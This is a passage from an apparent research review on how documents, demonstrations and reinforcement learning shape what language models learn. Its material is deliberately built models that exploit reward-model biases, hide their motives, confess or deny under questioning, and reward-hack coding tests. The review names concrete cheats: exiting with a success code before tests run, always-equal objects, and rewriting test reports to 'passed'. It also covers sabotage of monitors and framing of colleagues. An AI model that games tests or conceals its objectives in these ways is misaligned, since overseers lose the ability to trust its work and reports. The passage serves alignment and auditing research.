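Varying the documents while keeping the demonstrations fixed is the most direct way to test whether documents affect what a model learns from demonstrations. Baines and colleagues did this with their trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which both rules led to the same choice.

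The researchers then tested GLM-4.5-Air on voyages where the rules disagreed. After training on the charter documents, it followed the charter 90% of the time, and after training on the price documents, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples were the same in both cases, so the documents must have determined which rule the model learned from the examples. Because the examples also taught the task, the experiment is weaker evidence of what the documents would have done alone.

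This strongly supports the idea that documents shape how demonstrations generalize, but the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured price over the charter, the charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. The opposite replacement lowered the price model's rate from 92% to 46%.

The researchers found this surprising, but 164 examples can have a large effect because the other 98% give no reason to prefer either rule. Suppose a learner starts out considering the charter 1,000 times as likely as price. When the rules conflict, it expects a charter follower to make the cheap choice 5% of the time and a price follower to make it 95% of the time. Each conflicting example then divides the odds in favour of the charter by 19, so after three examples the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of price. Neural networks don't follow this calculation exactly,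 but it shows why a few clear examples can outweigh a large body of documents.

Haiku's demonstrations exploited a trained bias at only 31% of opportunities. The other 69% could also count as conflicting examples, but they did not fit a consistent alternative, because neither always answering normally nor always exploiting the biases would predict all the demonstrations. That may be why the missed opportunities did not cancel the effect of what Haiku had read, whereas price did cancel the effect of the charter.

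After the charter model had largely stopped following the charter, it still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Asking the model about the documents would therefore not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

Worked examples in the documents also mattered. Many of the charter documents showed AI dispatchers applying particular clauses. For two clauses that the later demonstrations left out, the researchers replaced these documents with an equal amount of general description, and the benefit on those clauses shrank in both models tested. A search of Haiku's documents could show whether they contain similar examples, such as a blog post that illustrates the colour-word bias with a Spanish reply. If there are many, some of the apparent generalization from stated facts could be imitation of those examples.

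Baines and colleagues also replaced the demonstrations with RL, using a different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Both rules again earned the same reward in the cases they used. With demonstrations, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% relative to a control. With RL and no written reasoning, the increase was 8%, and both the model with the charter documents and the control came to favour the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, RL slightly reduced the documents' effect. The model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. Most of these conditions had only one training run.

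Other studies also disagree about how well such effects survive. Baines and colleagues cite Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the effects tend to disappear when models are trained to reason, and Kutasov and colleagues (2026), who found that the effects can persist through RL.

The RL result is evidence against any general rule that reinforcement makes a model act on what it has read. The model could earn full reward by choosing the cheapest crew, which is a simpler rule than following the charter. In Haiku's case, by contrast, the researchers rewarded the behaviours that the documents described. Haiku would have had to learn 47 separate habits to earn as much reward without using the documents' general claim about reward models.

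## Other models that compare documents, demonstrations and reinforcement

The experiments on stated facts mostly changed the text a model was first trained on and kept its later training the same. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead trained copies of one model to have the same behaviour, some using documents and others using demonstrations.

### The same behaviour from documents or demonstrations

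The AuditBench team, which shares members with the Llama replication team, built 56 models for practising alignment audits. Each model plays an invented assistant, PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include giving Anthropic researchers only praise, hardcoding the expected outputs when the model can't solve a programming problem, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

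For each behaviour, the researchers trained some copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 6,000 chat transcripts, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. A version of Claude wrote the assistant's replies, with instructions to act as PRISM-4 with that behaviour. Other copies were trained on 40,000 documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had supposedly shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models to stop admitting to the behaviour, using either SFT or a contrastive method called KTO, producing four models per behaviour. They repeated the procedure on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, which also acquired the behaviours and rarely admitted to them.

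The researchers measured the strength of a behaviour by having one language model invent 50 situations that should bring it out and another grade each response out of 10. Strength is the share of responses that score at least 5. The paper plots these rates without listing them, but all 56 Llama models scored above the untrained Llama, whichever training method was used.

Even exact figures wouldn't allow a clean comparison of the routes, because the document-trained models had also trained on demonstrations by the time the researchers measured the behaviour's strength. The researchers had mixed 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour into every model's concealment training to keep the model from forgetting it. They report that documents were enough to induce a behaviour when the prompt named the model as PRISM-4. That name is a strong cue, and each model had only one behaviour to recall. Haiku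 had 52 biases to recall and no such cue, which may be why its documents raised the held-out biases by only 3 points.

### What the models could say about themselves

The confession rates are easier to interpret because the researchers also measured them before concealment training. They used 50 prompts that press the model to reveal a hidden behaviour, including some that force the opening words of its reply. The team's announcement gives the average rates.

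| | Taught by demonstrations | Taught by documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before concealment training | about 9% | about 51% |
| After concealment training with KTO | about 1% | about 2% |

The second row may describe models that the researchers have since replaced. They found that about 11% of their KTO training pairs rewarded the model for writing the user's next message, so they corrected the data and retrained those models. The first row doesn't depend on KTO.

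Models unsurprisingly confessed more after reading 40,000 descriptions of their behaviour. But the researchers' instructions for the documents also specified that PRISM-4 denies having the behaviour, so the models had presumably read that too. A model that fully matched its description would have denied everything, and these models confessed about half the time. This is slight evidence against the idea that Haiku used colour words in Spanish simply because it had read that AI assistants do. It is only slight because the prompts pushed hard for a confession and the documents may have described the behaviour far more often than the denials.

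The 9% for demonstrations is more surprising, since nothing in those transcripts described the behaviour. The Claude model that wrote them had instructions never to acknowledge it. The researchers see this as a sign of introspection. If a model can learn to describe its own behaviour by imitation, SFT could also have taught Haiku that its answers please reward models. However, some of the 9% may be lucky guesses, because behaviours such as flattery are easy to name when someone presses a chatbot for its faults.

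After concealment training, the content that document-trained models had read was still accessible. In one test, an auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 was allowed to have the model continue up to 100 passages of plain text, with no user or assistant turns. The agent identified the behaviour in 87% of runs on document-trained models taught concealment through SFT and in 83% of runs on those taught through KTO. The tool helped much less with models trained on transcripts. Two models can therefore behave alike in conversation even though only one has a description of its behaviour that it can readily express.

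### Imitation and contrast in concealment training

AuditBench contains a second comparison between imitation and contrast on Llama 3.3 70B. When a model confessed, another model rewrote its reply without the confession. SFT trained the model to imitate the rewritten replies, while KTO used them as good examples and the confessions as bad ones.

KTO resembles DPO but doesn't need the examples in pairs. For a response with probability *p* under the model and *p*₀ under the frozen copy, let *r* = log(*p*/*p*₀). Apart from optional weights, KTO tries to increase

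σ(*β*(*r* − *z*)) for a good example and σ(*β*(*z* − *r*)) for a bad one,

where *z* estimates how far the model has moved from the frozen copy overall. A confession therefore loses probability directly. Under SFT it loses probability only because the replies that SFT favours gain some.

SFT and KTO both reduced confessions on prompts outside the training data, but KTO reduced them more. AuditBench concludes that explicitly penalizing confessions matters. This fits DPO's advantage in the Llama replication, although SFT moved the behaviour in the wrong direction there and was only less effective than KTO in AuditBench.

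### Why AuditBench answers only part of the question

AuditBench tests whether a model extends a habit to new situations, as Haiku does when it uses camelCase for a new Python request. It has no equivalent of the held-out biases, because no model has a second behaviour that the documents link to the first and the demonstrations leave out. Hahm and colleagues' characters, which have two behaviours each, come much closer to one. AuditBench adds evidence that training on either documents or demonstrations can instil a single behaviour, and that the two methods leave the model with different amounts of knowledge about itself.

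### Learning to cheat from documents or from a prompt

Research on reward hacking offers a comparison that does include both RL and unrewarded behaviours. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

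Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose training is fully public, and the two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. The tasks were programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. A model could also pass by cheating: ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or changing the test report to "passed".

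The models learned about these cheats in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions during RL described the cheats and included a rule against using them. In the document version, the model trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the cheats, then on 100,000 ordinary examples of following instructions, and finally went through the same RL without any hints. Neither version included demonstrations of cheating, so the document version resembles the Haiku run that skipped SFT.

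Before RL, training on the documents had added to the models' knowledge more than it had changed their behaviour. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned the specific cheats 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. Without hints, they cheated very rarely on the coding tasks, while the original models never did. Haiku showed the same gap between knowledge and behaviour after training on its documents.

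RL then made these rare attempts frequent, but only in some models. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their document runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in any of its document runs. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, every model learned to cheat. With the documents alone, GPT-OSS evidently made too few successful attempts for RL to reinforce. One possible reason is that the GPT-OSS models had already been through all of OpenAI's post-training, while the Olmo runs began before any post-training.

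Even in the Olmo runs, the researchers had to encourage exploration, partly by sampling more responses to each problem. For example, a cheat that occurs in one of every thousand responses would appear in 6% of groups of 64 responses, but in under 1% of groups of 8. When a model fails to learn from documents and RL, the cause may therefore be too few samples as much as the documents. The same applies to Haiku, where demonstrations may have made up for a short RL stage.

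### Whether cheating spread to other behaviour

The researchers tested the finished models for behaviours that RL had not rewarded, such as disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague. The table shows their combined misalignment score for each run. The score equals one sixth of the sum of the four rates they report, so a plain average of those rates would be 1.5 times as high.

| Model | Told in the prompt | Taught by documents | Both |
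|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 12.8%, 10.0% | 10.1%, 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 6.3%, 5.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | did not learn to cheat | 2.3% |

The smaller Olmo scored two to three times as high with the document route as with the prompted route, but the larger Olmo showed no such difference. The two routes also began from different versions of Olmo and used different exploration settings. These results are therefore weak evidence that a model generalizes more from a cheat it has absorbed from documents than from one it reads about in its instructions. The comparison between documents alone and documents with hints is better controlled, and the hints made no clear difference to Olmo's scores.

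The researchers also ran the same RL with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo scored significantly higher when it could cheat, so the cheating itself contributed to its misalignment. The result for the smaller Olmo is less certain because it became more misaligned even when it couldn't cheat.

Results varied considerably between runs of an identical pipeline. The smaller Olmo framed a colleague in 65% of cases after one document run and 39% after another that differed only in random seed. That 26-point difference is nearly as large as Haiku's total gain of 28 points on held-out biases, but the two measures are too different for it to give Haiku's margin of error.

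### Where the replication departed from Anthropic's experiment

The most relevant difference is the effect of training on documents before RL. According to Golechha and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this training did not increase misalignment. In the replication, it made both the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS significantly more misaligned. Some of what looks like generalization from RL can therefore already be present in a document-trained model, at least when the documents are about cheating. Haiku's rise of only 3 points suggests that little of this happened with the held-out biases.

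Anthropic mixed its documents with ordinary pretraining text in various proportions, while the main replication runs used only synthetic documents. For the instruction stage, the replication used general examples instead of the coding transcripts Anthropic used, which came from an earlier production run. The replication researchers also replaced the graders with a stricter one and dropped two of the original six tests, so their scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

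Anthropic used its own production environments for RL, while the replication used programming contests with just three cheats. The replication's researchers suspect this difference matters because a model can easily memorize three cheats, whereas a large variety might push it towards a general tendency to seek reward. They haven't tested this. If they are right, Haiku's RL stage, with 47 biases spread over many kinds of request, was better suited to producing generalization than the replication's. "RL generalizes" would also be too broad a claim, since the result would depend on what RL rewards.

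### Whether imitation generally memorizes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and on visual navigation. In the card game, the model combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Only the models trained with RL coped with the new rule. However, RL started from a model that had already gone through SFT, which it needed to keep its answers in a usable format, so the comparison was between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

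If imitation generally teaches only the cases in the examples, the Llama result needs no special explanation. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and traced much of it to the training prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt specified the letters A to D instead.

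The researchers also built a fake version of the test, in which the prompt listed new commands but the game accepted only the old ones. A model could succeed only by ignoring its instructions. The table gives success rates for their Qwen model.

| Training | Original commands | Letters as commands | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, same commands throughout | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| SFT, commands varied | 91% | 92% | 0% |
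| SFT, commands varied, with written reasoning | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Short SFT, then RL | 90% | 76% | 0% |

The first model could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the list of commands because it never changed. Once the commands varied, SFT generalized to new ones better than RL did. But variety helped only with the kind of novelty it covered. On a larger grid with two boxes, success was 19% with fixed commands and 9% with varied ones. Success rose to 40% when the varied examples also included reasoning, compared with 10% for RL. Lin and colleagues tested only two tasks and two base models. With their other base model, RL did badly on Sokoban, solving only 43% of the puzzles even when they were familiar.

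The amount and source of the data also matter. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised their main model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but RL had generated eight attempts per problem. Training SFT on as many correct solutions as RL, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. The gap closed when SFT also included about 98,000 incorrect attempts, which matched the total number of responses used in RL.

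Solutions from the RL-trained version of the same model led to better generalization than solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. A mixture of mostly RL-model solutions and some Qwen3-14B solutions was better still, and with the larger dataset it outperformed RL. The researchers think larger datasets help because they include more of the rare solution methods, which are useful elsewhere.

In both studies, the most successful imitation used examples from a model that had already been through RL. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from such a model, and Hou and colleagues took most of their best data from one. These results show that imitation can pass on general behaviour from a model that has it, but do not show that imitation could have produced the behaviour without RL. This is enough for Haiku's case, because SFT only had to pass on behaviour that the instruction to please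 reward models had already produced.

### Losing an ability and failing to gain one

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many comparisons between SFT and RL measure whether a model keeps its existing abilities rather than whether it acquires new generalization. It also notes that the experiments behind the familiar slogan differ in training length and in whether the examples contain long reasoning.

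A result from Hou and colleagues may illustrate the problem. The model that imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions usually have ten options. That is far below chance, probably because the model had stopped giving answers in the form the grader expected. If so, the score is weak evidence about whether its reasoning transferred.

Llama also exploited the held-out biases less often after SFT than it had after document training. If SFT had only made it memorize the trained biases and had left everything else unchanged, the rate would have stayed the same. The slogan therefore predicts no gain from SFT, but something else must explain the fall.

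Forgetting could be that further cause. Lin and colleagues cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that SFT makes models forget more than RL does, because RL trains on the model's own current responses, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. But when Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama, neither SFT nor DPO used newly sampled responses. If DPO caused less forgetting, a likelier reason is that its loss compares the model with a frozen copy.

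### A general difference or a faulty dataset

The Llama training data met several of the conditions under which SFT generalizes. The model itself wrote the responses, the prompts were tens of thousands of varied conversations, and the examples covered 46 different biases. The data had no obvious counterpart to the fixed list of commands that misled the Sokoban models. It did lack one favourable condition, because the examples contained only final answers, without the reasoning that Højmark and colleagues kept in their successful SFT run. Haiku's examples also lacked reasoning, but its use of held-out biases still rose.

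More data of the kind that helped in mathematics would probably not have helped Llama. An incorrect solution can still contain useful steps, but a low-scoring response in the Llama data typically exploits no biases, so imitating it would only teach the model to answer normally. DPO can use such a response by training the model to move away from it. Studies of mathematical skill wouldn't reveal this advantage of contrastive training.

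DPO's advantage over SFT therefore probably holds fairly generally for this kind of training, and AuditBench supports that with a different contrastive method and 14 behaviours. The fall during SFT is more likely to be particular to the Llama experiment. The filtering fault that Sheshadri and colleagues suspect would explain a fall, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images, also treats the choice of training examples as a way to narrow the gap between the methods. Nobody has yet repeated the Llama SFT run with cleaner data, so forgetting could still be the cause. Under either explanation, that run is poor evidence that Haiku's demonstrations could not have contributed to its generalization.

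## Which stage taught concealment, and what internal features show

Both models also learned to hide why they exploited the biases. The stage that taught this is easier to identify than the stage that taught the exploitation, because the models hid their reasons reliably only when the researchers directly trained them to.

### Disclosure before and after concealment training

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had another language model write questions designed to draw an admission from Haiku. Some asked about an odd habit in an earlier answer, and others supplied the opening words of Haiku's reply. The researchers kept questions that worked in at least one of four attempts on an earlier version of the model, used most of them in RL and set some aside for testing.

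Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama at each stage with 100 three-turn conversations, led by a Claude-based questioner that adapted its approach as it went. They show Llama's rates in a chart and describe them in words.

| Stage | Haiku: responses that discuss the biases | Llama: conversations with a confession |
|---|---|---|
| After documents | 42% | common |
| After training to exploit biases | 39% (SFT) | common (DPO) |
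| After training to conceal | 3% (RL) | near zero (a second round of DPO) |

Human checks suggest Haiku's true final rate was below 3%. The earlier rates probably overstate how open the model was, because the selection favoured effective questions. The filter kept a question if at least one of four attempts drew an admission, so a question that draws an admission 5% of the time has a 19% chance of passing, while one that does so half the time has a 94% chance. After SFT, the researchers asked the model why it wrote Python in camelCase, and it mentioned reward-model biases in 23% of responses. A general question about its strange behaviour drew an admission in 5%.

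SFT had little opportunity to teach concealment. The researchers removed demonstrations that contained admissions, but the remaining ones were responses to ordinary requests, which are rarely about a chatbot's motives.

RL gave the model a strong incentive to conceal. The concealment reward ranged from −5 to 5, while exploiting all the other biases together could earn at most 2. A response that exploited every other bias but admitted it would score −3, while one that exploited nothing and admitted nothing would score 5. The model also produced plenty of admissions and non-admissions to learn from. At a disclosure rate of 39%, a group of eight responses to the same question has a 98% chance of including at least one of each. It is therefore unsurprising that 100 steps were enough to teach concealment.

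Haiku's RL stage rewarded exploitation and concealment together, but Llama learned them in separate stages. For the second round of DPO, the researchers paired confessions with denials obtained by instructing the model to lie about its habits. Llama's exploitation of the held-out biases had already risen by then, so it didn't need concealment training to generalize.

### Why stating the penalty was not enough

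The documents described a reward-model penalty for admissions and a fictional follow-up study in which language models never mention reward models when asked about their habits. Haiku should therefore have concealed its motives whether it was pursuing high scores or conforming to descriptions of AI assistants. But it often confessed when questioned, as the document-trained models in AuditBench did.

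Ignorance of the penalty is unlikely to explain Llama's admissions. In a conversation that Sheshadri and colleagues published, Llama attributes its odd habits to reward-model biases and adds that reward models give such admissions extremely low scores.

The penalty was one of Haiku's 47 trained biases, so its rate can be compared with those of the other biases. If every response without a disclosure counts as applying the penalty, the rate was 58% after training on documents, 61% after SFT and 97% after RL. In log-odds, it rose by 0.12 during SFT and 3.0 during RL, while the held-out biases rose by 0.72 and 0.46. SFT therefore seems to have spread exploitation to colour words in Spanish much more than it spread concealment to questions about motives.

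Part of this difference may come from the tests. The researchers measured colour words on ordinary requests but concealment on questions that an earlier model had failed. On ordinary requests, Haiku would have complied with the penalty almost every time because it had no reason to mention reward models. The comparison would be fairer if the colour-word test used equally persistent requests for Spanish without colour words.

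The demonstrations may also have been too unlike an interrogation. Helping with Python and writing a Spanish reply are both ordinary assistance, so a tendency learned from one could easily carry over to the other, but explaining one's own behaviour is a different kind of task. Researchers could test this by adding demonstrations in which the model answers questions about unrelated habits, such as its use of headings, with harmless explanations that don't mention training.

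Another possibility is that the documents taught disclosure by example. They contain half a million discussions of reward-model biases, and learning to predict them makes a model more likely to discuss the biases whenever the subject comes up. The documents state the rule against admissions but discuss the biases freely. A new set of documents could include transcripts in which assistants deflect questions about the biases, though these would demonstrate deflection rather than only state the rule.

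Earlier assistant training may also have mattered. Both models had learned to answer users' questions before training on the documents, and a false denial conflicts with that more directly than a stray colour word does. If assistant training hindered concealment, a model without it should conceal more after the same documents and demonstrations. Nobody appears to have tested any of these explanations.

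The Llama results show that the difference isn't specific to Haiku. Llama's first round of DPO apparently rewarded neither the held-out biases nor concealment, yet the model exploited those biases more afterward and still confessed often. A similar check may be possible on the Haiku run that skipped SFT, because its RL stage had no disclosure penalty and no adversarial questions. If that model admitted less after RL than before, a general tendency to please reward models could have produced some concealment without any direct reward for it.

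### What the models still reveal

Concealment training did not remove what Haiku had learned about the biases. The final model can still list all 52 when someone asks about the Oxford study by name, even though RL penalized mentioning them. It mainly avoids connecting them to its own behaviour.

Haiku also reveals the biases more often outside the assistant's role. When Marks and colleagues had it continue plain text about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% of the continuations attributed the habits to reward-model biases. When it wrote both sides of a conversation about its behaviour, the simulated user revealed the biases in 1.2% of transcripts and the assistant in 0.2%. Both techniques worked on Llama after training on the documents and after the first round of DPO, but almost never after concealment training. Llama's concealment therefore extended further beyond the assistant's role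 than Haiku's. Llama learned concealment from preference pairs and Haiku from rewards, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in scope to the training method.

Shenoy and colleagues learned more about the finished Llama by using an introspection adapter, a small set of added parameters trained to make models report behaviours they have learned. In answer to 100 general questions, the model described 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one it had picked up by generalization. It never said it was trying to score well with reward models. Llama may have had no such general aim, but the adapter was trained on models with a single behaviour each, so it may be poor at making a model report what many behaviours have in common.

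Confessions are weak evidence of an objective. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and reward hacking. The model had no training in either, but it falsely confessed on four questions, including to having a hidden objective. Some admissions after document training may also come from a tendency to agree with the questioner, especially when the question contains the accusation.

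The documents were useful to investigators in the blind auditing game. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found them and worked out the objective, while a fourth team that could only converse with the model did not. The documents show where the training data stated the biases, but not which stage made the model act on them.

### Features inside Haiku

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder approximates this list as

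*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*v*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*v*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *v* is a fixed direction, and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Training keeps most of the *f* values at zero for any given token. Researchers call each direction and its strength a feature, and they label it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Marks and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a million features on the middle layer of the finished Haiku, using text that included some of the documents about biases. They then took 100 ordinary conversations and checked which features were active on the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. Of the 83 features active on more than 90% of these tokens, two were related to reward-model biases, and these two were active on 96% and 91% of the tokens.

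A feature that responds to discussions of AI assistants might also respond to any chat, since the documents are full of assistants. The researchers also caution that they thought to look at this token only after noticing one such feature. Running the same autoencoder on the original Haiku would show whether the features were already active there.

As a different control, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related tool that covers all of the model's layers. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, responded almost only to the invented study and its biases. It was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one when they presented the same words without the chat format, so the format was activating it rather than the topic. The one exception was a request for a poem, which is relevant to one of the biases.

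They also suppressed this feature and several related ones to see whether the behaviour changed.

| Behaviour | Training status | Normal rate | With features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the task after a poem | held out | about 48% | about 12% |
| Urging the user to report crimes, after a list of law schools | held out | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote, after the same list | trained | 56% | 0% |

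This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the features' activity alone. It also fits the idea that exploitation spread from the trained biases to the held-out ones through something they had in common. However, there are only a few examples, and the last two rates come from the same prompt, with 50 samples in each condition.

When the model suggested chocolate as a soup ingredient, however, the bias features contributed only weakly. Stronger connections ran directly from general cooking features to the word "chocolate", which suggests that post-training had also taught a separate habit. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to vegetables. A trained bias can apparently depend on both a specific habit and the shared mechanism. Held-out biases had no direct training to create such a habit, which may help explain why the two groups responded differently to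 RL, but one recipe example can't establish how common these habits are.

The evidence for colour words in Spanish is weaker. Marks and colleagues measured the effect of a feature *f* on a piece of text by comparing the text's log-probability at two settings:

log *p*(text | *f* × (1 + *α*)) − log *p*(text | *f* × (1 − *α*)).

Setting *α* = 1 compares doubling the feature with switching it off, while *α* = 4 compares five times its normal strength with minus three times. For a Spanish story containing colour words, no reward-model-bias feature ranked among the 100 most influential at *α* = 1, but at *α* = 4 the highest ranked 30th by the size of its effect. After seeing results, the researchers chose to use *α* = 4 and ignore the effect's direction, because some bias features unexpectedly made the biased text less likely when strengthened.

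Even if suppressing these features had a clear effect, that wouldn't establish that the model was pursuing a high score, because the features could represent "habits of AI assistants described in the Oxford study". Training a model on documents that leave out reward would also help, by showing whether similar features appear and have similar effects.

### Features inside Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues used an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama. They examined the 20 features most active on the token that opens the assistant's turn and singled out feature 30277. In the finished model's answers, this feature was active where the model quoted a country's population, added a needless decimal, recommended films or encouraged voting. It was also active on the documents where they mention the Oxford study and where they describe the biases.

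The researchers take this as a sign that Llama learned a common mechanism for these behaviours. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms and machine learning discussions. Populations and decimals might activate it because they look technical, though that explanation works less well for films and voting. All the published examples also involve biases that Haiku's researchers trained. If the Llama team held out the same five biases as in Haiku's main run, the examples don't show whether the feature is involved in held-out behaviour. Suppressing the feature during Spanish replies would test this directly.

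All three trained versions of Llama are public, and an independent researcher compared their features using the same Goodfire autoencoder and the concealment training dataset of 3,573 pairs of concealing and confessing responses. The researcher had previously found 43 features that were more active on concealing responses, and tracked four features across the three versions. The table shows each feature's average activity on concealing responses minus its average on confessing ones.

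| Feature | After documents | After first DPO | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 (appreciative deflection) | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |
| 33404 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |

The first two features distinguish confessions from concealing responses only after concealment training, which matches the fall in confessions. Feature 33404 doesn't fit, because its difference was largest after training on the documents, when Llama still confessed readily. The researcher suggests it might be an early, crude signal to hide something. It could equally reflect the subject matter, since confessions discuss reward models and concealing responses mostly don't.

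The comparison has several other limits. Concealment training used these same pairs, so the final model had already learned to favour one response in each. The models were processing finished responses without the preceding question, not deciding what to answer. The analysis averaged activity over the whole response before applying the autoencoder. Four features chosen from 43 are a small and selective sample. The analysis also used statistical tests for independent samples, although the data were paired.

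### When the objective formed

Most of the evidence from features comes from finished models, so it can't show when models learned the objective. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reinforced a general circuit for pleasing reward models. This is plausible because the held-out behaviours increased during fine-tuning, but they didn't trace the circuit in earlier versions of Haiku. Marks and colleagues briefly tried a method for comparing features between training stages and found it ineffective for their audit, though they didn't study it enough to be confident.

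Tracking when a feature becomes active would also not be enough, because a feature's activity and influence can change separately. As a simplification, suppose that a feature with strength *f* raises the log-odds of a colour word by *w* × *f*. Document training might set *f* to 1 in every chat but leave *w* at 0.1. If SFT then raised *w* to 1, the feature's effect would grow tenfold while its activity stayed the same. Measurements of activity would point to the documents, and measurements of behaviour to SFT. Both would be correct, because the documents would have created the representation and SFT would have connected it to the model's answers.

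A better experiment would suppress the same bias features at every stage and measure how much exploitation of the held-out biases falls. The researchers would have to check separately at each stage that the features still had the same meaning. If suppression had little effect after training on the documents but a large effect after SFT, the demonstrations would have made the behaviour depend on those features. If the effect became large only after RL, reinforcement would have done so. In Haiku, the held-out rate rose at both stages, so the effect of suppression could well grow at both.
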